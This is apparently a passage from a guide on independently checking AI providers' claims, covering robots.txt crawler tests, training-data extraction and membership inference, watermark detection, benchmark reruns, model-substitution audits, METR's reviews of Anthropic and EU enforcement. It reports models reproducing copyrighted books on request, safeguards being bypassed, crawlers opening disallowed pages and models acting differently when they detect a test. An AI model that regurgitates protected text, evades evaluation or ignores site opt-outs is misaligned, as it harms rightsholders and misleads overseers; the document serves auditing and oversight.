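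Applebot obeyed in the two-website test but scored 4% here. The cause could be impostors using Apple's name, or the wording of the file, which let Googlebot in and didn't mention Applebot. If Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file doesn't name it, it had permission. A tester should therefore name each crawler in the file.

The low scores for PerplexityBot and Bytespider don't show a broken promise, since neither company had promised to obey. The AI Act still requires ByteDance, as a model provider, to have a policy for respecting rights reservations.

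Providers can also change their promises. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now says the rules "may not apply" because a user starts each visit. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User opened disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. Those visits would have broken OpenAI's promise from early 2025, but they don't break its current one. Anthropic says all its bots obey robots.txt, so the same visits by its Claude-User would break a current promise.

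TollBit, which collected the 2026 data, sells tools for controlling crawlers and counts every request for a closed page as a violation, regardless of what the crawler's operator has promised. Its *State of the AI Bots* put the share of requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reported a TollBit figure of 30% for the fourth quarter. These overall figures combine many companies' bots, so neither can support a finding about one provider.

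Server logs show who collected a page, but not what happened to it afterwards. Google and Apple let websites opt out of AI training through the robots.txt entries Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended. Their ordinary crawlers still collect the same pages for search, so the logs look the same whether or not the company honours the opt-out. A provider can also get a page from Common Crawl or another supplier without visiting the site. And if a provider hasn't named its crawler, which the AI Accountability Lab found was the case in Mistral's summary, the tester may not know which visits to count.

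### Testing what a model trained on

#### Asking for the text

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a text is to give it the opening and ask it to continue word for word. The tester should count only long matches and turn off web search so that the model can't look the text up.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, then repeatedly asked for more. With plain requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused plain requests. But across the 11 in-copyright books the researchers tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text.

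Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can run a fixed copy without the provider's filters. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered large parts of some books from Meta's Llama models.

If a model reproduces several pages of a book word for word, that is close to conclusive evidence that the text was in its training data, because such a long match wouldn't happen by chance. But it doesn't show where the provider got the text, which might have come from a licensed copy, a pirate library or many websites quoting the book. A failed attempt to extract the text proves very little, and the finding is then "not shown", because the model may have trained on the text without memorising it or a filter may have blocked the answer.

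#### Membership inference

Testers use membership inference to try to detect whether a model was trained on a text it can't reproduce. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to give slightly higher probabilities to the words in texts it was trained on. The tester measures the probabilities for the disputed text and compares them with those for texts that were not in the training data.

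Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that the test gives a random training text a higher score than a random outside text. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so they knew which texts were in it. They matched the two groups of texts for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best methods had an average AUC of only 0.68.

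A test with an AUC of 0.68 would provide poor evidence against a provider. If the scores for training texts and outside texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of outside texts would catch only about 16% of training texts. If a text had a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to about 76%.

The results are weak mainly because a large model may see a text only once or a few times among billions of others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier methods had done poorly only because they used too little computing power. They trained more than 4,000 models for comparison, which no ordinary tester could afford, and still got an AUC below 0.7 under realistic conditions. Repetition made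 training texts easier to detect, with the AUC rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

Some older studies reported higher AUCs, around 0.8, because they compared old texts the model had trained on with newer texts it hadn't. A test can separate those groups using differences in date or wording, without detecting training. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched comparison texts could shift the AUC by up to 0.42. A newspaper that compares its 2022 articles with its 2026 articles would have this problem. The newspaper can check for it by training a simple program to sort the two groups by their words, without using the AI model. If the program succeeds, the comparison is unfair. In OLMo-Detect, such a program did no better than chance.

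#### Planting a marker

A rightsholder can prepare fair comparison texts in advance instead of searching for them later, as *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) recommends. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 versions of an invented sentence, picks one at random to publish and keeps the other 999 secret. When the model comes out, the publisher ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the published version, that version is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking and would reach the top ten only 1% of the time. A top-ten rank is therefore good evidence that the model trained on it.

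The difficulty is getting the model to learn the marker. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented sentences in books and trained a fairly small model on them. They couldn't tell whether the model had trained on a medium-length sentence, even one repeated 100 times. For longer sentences repeated many times, detection reached an AUC of 0.75, but a provider that removes duplicate text before training might delete these sentences.

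A provider could also reword texts before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that evidence used in court must hold up even if the provider does this. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 for its markers even after full paraphrasing, but its test needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

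In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) use only the text a model writes to detect whether it was trained on a particular collection of documents. They first edit the documents so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together unusually often, then look for the same pairs in the model's output. Across four models and three datasets, they detected the pattern with less than a 1% chance of a false alarm, even when the marked documents made up less than 5% of the training text. But they showed this for fine-tuning, which uses much less text than the main training run.

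Markers can also extend the crawler test. If a publisher puts a marker only on pages that it has closed to GPTBot, and a later OpenAI model shows signs of having trained on it, the text got into the training data despite the opt-out. The log can help show whether GPTBot collected it. If GPTBot didn't, the text may have come through a supplier or a copy on another site. This method doesn't work for texts that went online before they were marked.

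### Checking that output carries a mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires synthetic text, images, audio and video to carry a machine-readable mark. According to the European Commission, this duty applies to providers of AI systems, not providers of models. OpenAI therefore has to make sure ChatGPT's output is marked, but if another firm builds an image app on OpenAI's model, that firm has to make sure the app's output is marked.

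The system's launch date and the date it made the image also matter. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December, so an unmarked image that an older system made in November is not evidence of a breach.

A basic test has four steps:

1. Generate about 300 outputs of one type with ordinary prompts, and save the original files.
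2. Run the detector on them, and on 300 similar items that people are known to have made.
3. Edit copies of the outputs as a normal user might, by cropping or compressing images, or by shortening, translating or rewording text.
4. Run the detector again and report the results for each type of edit separately.

If the detector finds a mark in all 300 originals, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate for similar prompts. If it finds the mark in 270 of them after an edit, the detection rate is 90%, give or take about 3 points. The test also needs the human-made items, because a detector that labelled everything "AI" would score 100% on the originals too.

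*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) checked image generators by reading their documentation, inspecting code where it was available and examining images. It found only two cases of invisible watermarking. The study predates the legal duty, so it can't show non-compliance. It also accepted providers' statements that they used a mark, even when it didn't detect one, so its count combines observed practice with providers' own claims.

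The loss of a mark after an edit isn't necessarily a breach either, because the Act limits the duty to what is technically feasible. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, note that ordinary edits weaken the statistical evidence in marked text and that human writing can resemble machine output. Marks are also weak where the text allows little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities. A tester should therefore try long, free-form passages before concluding that a product doesn't mark its text.

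The biggest practical problem is access to a detector. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Article 50 requires no shared test method, no independent audit and no detector outside the vendor's control. Without a detector they can use, testers can't tell whether a vendor's outputs carry a hidden mark.

### Rerunning published evaluations

When a company reports a score on a public benchmark, an outsider can check it by running the same questions. The outsider needs the same versions of the benchmark and the model, and the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and reasoning settings. If the company hasn't published these details, a different score may only reflect differences in how the two tests were run.

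Some difference is normal even with identical settings, because models vary their answers. Suppose a company reports 90% on 500 questions and the rerun gives 87%. If each answer were an independent draw with a 90% chance of being right, the margin for the difference between two runs would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The 3-point gap could therefore be due to chance. The real margin is usually smaller, because a model gets many questions consistently right or consistently wrong. Running the benchmark five times measures the margin better.

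A rerun can confirm a model's benchmark score without showing that the model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, because the model may have trained on the questions. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty. If the model scores 90% on the public set and 70% on the new one, the public score probably overstates its ability, though the tester should first confirm with other models that the new questions aren't harder. Outsiders often can't repeat tests for dangerous capabilities, because companies may run them on unreleased versions without the usual safeguards.

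#### Is it the same model?

A score or system card is useful to a customer only if it describes the model the customer gets. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a service could differ from its description. It might use a smaller model, a compressed version, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family.

If a model's weights are open, the tester can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sends each prompt to the service once and checks where the answer ranks among answers from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally common. The researchers tried this on three public services.

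Honest services can still differ because each host chooses its own settings, such as how much randomness to allow. A test that ignores this would wrongly flag honest hosts. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for answers that remain unlikely for the claimed model at any level of randomness. Its evaluation used 143,955 responses from six substitute models and 26 honest services for two open-weight models. One audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in charges and two to eight minutes of computing on a GPU.

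A tester who sends 200 requests is very likely to encounter substitution if it is frequent. If a host uses a substitute model for one answer in ten, the chance that the tester receives no substituted answers is less than one in a billion. If it does so for one in 100, the chance is about 13%. The host may not be the model's developer, in which case a substitution counts against the host, not the developer.

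These methods don't work for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, because outsiders have no trusted copy. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface, without control over sampling or access to logs. The best available substitute is to send the same set of prompts on release day and every month afterwards, saving the answers each time. A clear shift in the answers shows that the service has changed, but not whether the provider replaced the model, retrained it or altered its instructions.

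### Obstacles to testing

Before starting, a tester should read and save the provider's terms of use, which may restrict automated queries or attempts to extract training data. Results obtained by breaking the terms can still be valid, but the provider would have grounds to close the account, and the breach could lead to a legal claim. Anyone planning a large study should get legal advice first. A tester whose account is blocked during the test should publish the number of completed trials and the date of the block, but shouldn't assume that the provider was hiding something, because thousands of similar prompts can also trigger automatic abuse filters.

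Models can change or disappear before anyone repeats a test. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's interface. A tester should therefore save the exact model name, the settings, the date and every raw answer. Running the same few prompts at the start and end of testing can reveal an unannounced update in between.

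A provider could also recognise a test. The rank-based study warns of "benchmark evasion", in which a service handles familiar test questions differently from ordinary requests. The model may behave more carefully, too, when a prompt looks like a test. Testers can make both less likely by using natural prompts, mixing them with ordinary work and spreading them over several weeks. They can also give the model the same task twice, once in the benchmark's usual format and once as a customer would write it. If the model does much better on the benchmark version across many tasks, the published score is a poor guide to what customers get, whatever the cause.

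## Reading a third-party audit

Outsiders can't inspect a company's internal operations, but some companies let an examiner do so and publish its findings. They may call the work an audit, a review, an assessment or a certification, but the name is a poor guide to what the examiner did. Before using such a report as evidence, a reader has to find out which claim the examiner checked and how thoroughly.

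### Four products that companies offer as proof

Suppose a customer asks a provider for independent proof that it follows its own safety rules. The provider could send any of four genuine documents, but only one would provide that proof.

A **model evaluation** describes how a model behaved when an outside team tested it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in about ten hours. That result is good evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI then did what its safety framework required.

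A **compliance review** does address that question. The reviewer compares the company's conduct with each rule in the framework, using internal records and interviews, while the public has only system cards. Of the four, this is the closest to a third-party audit of a safety obligation. It can still mislead readers, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

A **management-system certificate** covers how an organisation runs itself. The best-known one for AI uses the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier checks that the organisation has policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way of correcting problems. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The "statement of applicability" is worth asking for, because it lists the controls the organisation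 adopted and gives its reasons for leaving out others.

A **security attestation**, most often a SOC 2 report, contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that protect a system and its data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Both cover only the system the company described to the accountants. If that system is the service customers send prompts to, the report may not cover the machines where the company trains models and stores their weights.

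METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has published several reports on Anthropic. These are the best-documented outside examinations of an AI developer, but they fit none of the descriptions above. They mostly judge whether the company's arguments about risk are sound. METR has explained that it never meant to claim that it had audited anything, so a headline about "METR's audit of Anthropic" would be inaccurate.

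### What to ask about any examination

Five questions bring out most of what a reader needs:

- **Who chose the examiner, and who paid?** Payment by the company doesn't make a report worthless, but an examiner that hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle.
- **What standard did the examiner apply?** "Adequate" means little unless the reader knows what would have counted as inadequate.
- **What did the examiner see?** An examiner who read only the company's own account can test its logic, but not its facts.
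- **Who could edit or withhold the report?** A company's right to comment on errors is much weaker than a right to remove passages or stop publication.
- **How confident is the conclusion, and what does it rest on?** Two examiners may both agree that a risk is low, one because the safeguards work and the other because the model is too weak to do much harm.

Letting a company withhold audit reports weakens a published approval most when the company has commissioned several audits. Suppose, with invented rates, that an auditor approves 90% of companies that manage their risks well and 20% of those that don't, and that a reader starts with a 50% estimate that a company manages its risks well. If each company commissions one audit, a published approval raises the estimate to 82%, even if the company could have withheld a bad report. If each company instead commissions five audits and publishes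 only a favourable one, 67% of the badly managed companies would have an approval to publish, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent, and seeing one would raise the estimate only to 60%.

A reader should therefore ask whether the company announced the review before it began and what happened to any earlier reviews, since it is informative if the company announced a review and no report appeared.

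### Two METR reports on Anthropic

METR published the two reports in the table sixteen days apart. Both are about the same company, but they differ on nearly every question in the list.

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether Anthropic had good grounds for claiming that risk from misaligned models was low | How much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of that is due to AI |
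| Evidence seen | Anthropic's internal risk report | About 15 staff interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication and redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

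No outside standard exists for these subjects, so in both cases METR gave its own judgement rather than a pass or a fail.

#### The October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

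In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

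A company could truthfully quote the first of those sentences and still mislead readers, because the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but relied on only part of its case. The argument from limited capabilities also covers only the models that existed in July, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. Evidence that the safeguards worked might have applied to the next model too.

The doubt about detection matters as much, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the audit's methods could have missed a higher risk. That leaves the evidence about capabilities.

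Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could notice a bad inference or a contradiction, but they had little chance of finding out if Anthropic had misreported a test result. Access to the internal report was still useful because it contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

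Anthropic had the right to block publication of this review but didn't use it. The reviewers state that the company's feedback on the text led only to minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. The harsh wording, such as "far from adequate", supports their account and makes it seem unlikely that they softened the review to avoid a veto, though a reader can't rule that out.

A fair summary would be: "Reviewers who read Anthropic's internal report tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough." "Independent experts confirm Claude is safe" would overstate their conclusion. Anthropic's report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, but Claude is the company's own model, so its review doesn't count as a second outside opinion.

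METR had judged a report's conclusion separately from its argument before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. Anthropic had relied heavily on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests, so that agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's report was sound.

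#### The November assessment

For the later assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

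Several ranges surround that figure, and they mean different things:

- METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This is the staff's overall judgement.
- On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR measured growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers statistical error in one method.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
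- Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4.

The ranges are easy to mix up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) turns METR's judgement into a confidence interval by writing "CI ~1.3x-3x". The verdict also wasn't unanimous, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes it to "most METR staff who worked on the assessment".

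METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore provides no evidence either way about that division. In any audit, it is useful to look for checks that were planned but not completed, and METR deserves credit for disclosing this one.

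### When the company hides the key evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement on redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

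The published benchmark analysis on its own points to some acceleration, since even the lowest alternative estimate is above 1. It provides weaker support for the figure of two, because the estimate varies so much with the method and because, as METR acknowledged, models are close to the top score on many of the benchmarks.

Readers have to take other findings much more on trust. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and outsiders can't rework that number. A careful reader can record only that "METR, having seen internal evidence, estimates about 80%, with substantial uncertainty". The claim itself is "not shown" to the public, although METR's opinion still deserves more weight than a guess from someone who saw none of the evidence.

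The hidden evidence isn't necessarily damning. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that many people would find alarming, which makes it less likely that the company hid the evidence only to protect its image. The stated reason is also plausible, because a rival could learn from details of how Anthropic trains its models. But Anthropic may still have removed more than that reason justifies, and only someone who has seen the removed passages can judge whether it did.

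It helps to check whether the examiner assessed the redactions as well as the evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the company's report with and without redactions and judged them justified. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version of the May review, METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. If a report has no redaction statement, the reader can't tell which of these situations applies.

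An auditor who can read both the public and private versions of a document can also spot differences in tone. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it sounded much more certain than the company was.

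On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. No outsider could have argued the second point convincingly from the public wording.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had set a stricter test six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and disagree with their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra adds that publishing evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to pick a friendly one. The November assessment fell well short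 of that test because of Anthropic's choice, not METR's.

### How deep an examination can go

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked how an outside body could check whether a company follows its framework. They weighed plausible options for six design questions, then suggested a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. The examples below show how much the answers can differ.

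| Design question | A light review | A demanding review |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it? | One firm that the company picks | A team with both auditing and AI expertise, with no other business from the company |
| What can the reviewer use? | Documents that the company selects | Records the reviewer asks for, interviews and access to systems |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | A general opinion | A reasoned verdict on every rule |
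| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The findings, with an account of any redactions |
| What happens to the findings? | Management may consider them | The company must fix serious failures before it releases a model |
| When does it happen? | Once, after release | Regularly, and before major releases |

Two companies can therefore both claim a "third-party compliance review" when the reviews have almost nothing in common. A reader who can find all six answers in the published reports has a good basis for comparing the reviews. If a report lacks some of those answers, that is a reason to give it less weight.

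*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, Homewood and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to label these differences. Level 1 resembles the best outside testing that companies already commission, with limited access and a fixed end date. At higher levels, auditors have more access and time, and they also examine the organisation as a whole. Level 4 means continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Governments might want this kind of assurance before relying on a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

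The top of this scale differs from present practice in its resistance to deception. After its 2025 pilot with Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. The October 2026 review, written from a single company document, would not have been robust either. Both reviews are useful for checking whether an honest company has reasoned well, but they offer little protection against a dishonest one.

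An audit's level describes how thorough the audit was, not its result, so a company could fail a Level 2 audit and still advertise that it had one.

Cotra doubts that the field is ready for formal audits. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too general to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have investigators gather new evidence, as scientists do, and develop standards from it. This is a strong objection to a certificate that declares a model "safe", but a weaker one to a compliance review, because some rules in safety frameworks are specific enough to check now. For example, an auditor could use internal records to establish whether OpenAI wrote a misalignment safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex, and would not need to determine how dangerous the model was.

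### What the law requires

No EU rule requires providers of general-purpose models to hire an outside body to audit their compliance. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but providers may do the testing themselves.

The Code's safety chapter goes further, because its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if its model is about as safe as an existing reference model, or if it looked for suitable evaluators in good time and failed to appoint any. The evaluators test the model, but the company itself reviews each year whether it has kept to its framework, so a signatory can honour the chapter without anyone independent checking this.

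California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The laws in New York and Illinois resemble SB 53, but they may still differ from it on whether an audit is required. SB 1047 and SB 53 differ on this point, though they came from the same legislature a year apart. A reader can check each statute for a clause that requires an audit by an independent auditor, which is a much stronger duty than having to describe any outside assessments. If there is such a clause, the next things to check are how often the audit takes place, what it covers and who receives the report.

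Voluntary pledges need the same close reading. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the company signed a White House accord promising to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep that promise with model evaluations alone.

### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Companies object that examinations are expensive, which is a fair objection for a small firm but a weak one for the largest developers. The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year. At an assumed $1 million per person-year, that would be about $530,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. The estimate leaves out the company's own staff time, and a full compliance review could take several times as long, but the cost would still be small for a company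 of that size.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve with money, because the companies they would examine also want to hire them. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. After finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, the report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and others, one writer joined Anthropic and one adviser joined OpenAI. Every report of this kind should therefore disclose job talks, although none of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

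Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so giving evaluators deep access is the best way to be accountable without publishing everything. Homewood and colleagues also see a real information security risk in reviews, but think practices from other industries can reduce it. These concerns justify hiding a training method from rivals, but not hiding the examiner's verdict, the list of what the examiner asked for and didn't get, or the fact that something is missing. If a company withholds those as well, readers have to take the audit on trust, as they would the company's own declaration.

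Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. The most serious of these three objections is its dependence on the client. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

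METR is more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than most auditors are. It is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Financial auditors are paid by the companies they audit, but US law limits what other services they can sell to those clients, requires lead partners to rotate, and subjects the firms to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Nobody inspects METR, so readers have to judge it by its published work.

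In 2026, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and October, and in November it criticised the wording of the August report and disclosed the redactions. This counts against the idea that METR simply pleases its host. However, METR also agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low. That may be because the risk was low, but it means these reviews don't yet show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep running.

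Anthropic has since changed the terms. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also announced that it was working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and set out criteria for independence, such as holding no equity in the company. Readers should ask whether each evaluator does other business with Anthropic.

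Removing the veto resolves one complaint, and the larger team partly resolves another, but the evaluators still lack authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR has noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could publish a complaint but could not demand any documents.

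## Turning to regulators, complaint channels and insiders

The AI Office can demand documents that METR and other invited evaluators can only request. When public evidence isn't enough to check a claim, an outsider can try to get the Office to ask the company, or find someone inside the company who already knows the answer. Either could settle the claim, but the outsider may never learn the result.

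### What the AI Office can do, step by step

The Office usually starts with informal dialogue. If that isn't enough, the Commission can send a formal request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request can cover the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The reply is still the provider's own account, but it is better evidence than a blog post because the Commission can fine the provider for a misleading reply.

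If the replies don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It doesn't have to wait for replies if it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, as one reason to start such an investigation. A researcher with strong evidence of a systemic risk could therefore take it to a panel member, though a response isn't guaranteed.

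These evaluations can examine much more than an outsider's tests can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, allows access to a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and anything else the provider's employees can reach. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers do, so the provider is less likely to recognise a test and treat it differently.

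The Commission can then request corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three:

- steps to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which covers providers' representatives in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first measure doesn't mention Article 55, so the Office apparently can't use it to make a provider fix security that the Office thinks is inadequate. It needs an evaluation to support the second measure, or has to use the much harsher third one. A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, so a case can end without a finding that the provider broke the law.

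The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, ignored a request or refused access to a model. A provider that withholds its records therefore risks a fine even if nobody can prove what they contain.

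Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, its procedural rules allow it to keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement.

The Commission has up to five years after a breach ends to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts that period, normally up to a ten-year limit. An outsider's archived evidence may therefore be useful long after the provider has fixed the problem.

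### Three ways to report a suspected breach

The AI Office has offered a whistleblower tool since November 2025. By August 2026 it also had a complaint tool and a channel for downstream companies.

| | Complaint tool | Downstream channel | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any person or organisation | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model | People with a professional connection to a provider |
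| What it covers | AI systems that the Office supervises | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | Violations by model providers, and by providers of systems that the Office supervises |
| Anonymous? | No | No | Yes |
| What the sender hears | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the Office's remit | The same, plus a chance to comment before the Commission closes proceedings that the complaint started | Progress and follow-up questions, through a secure inbox |

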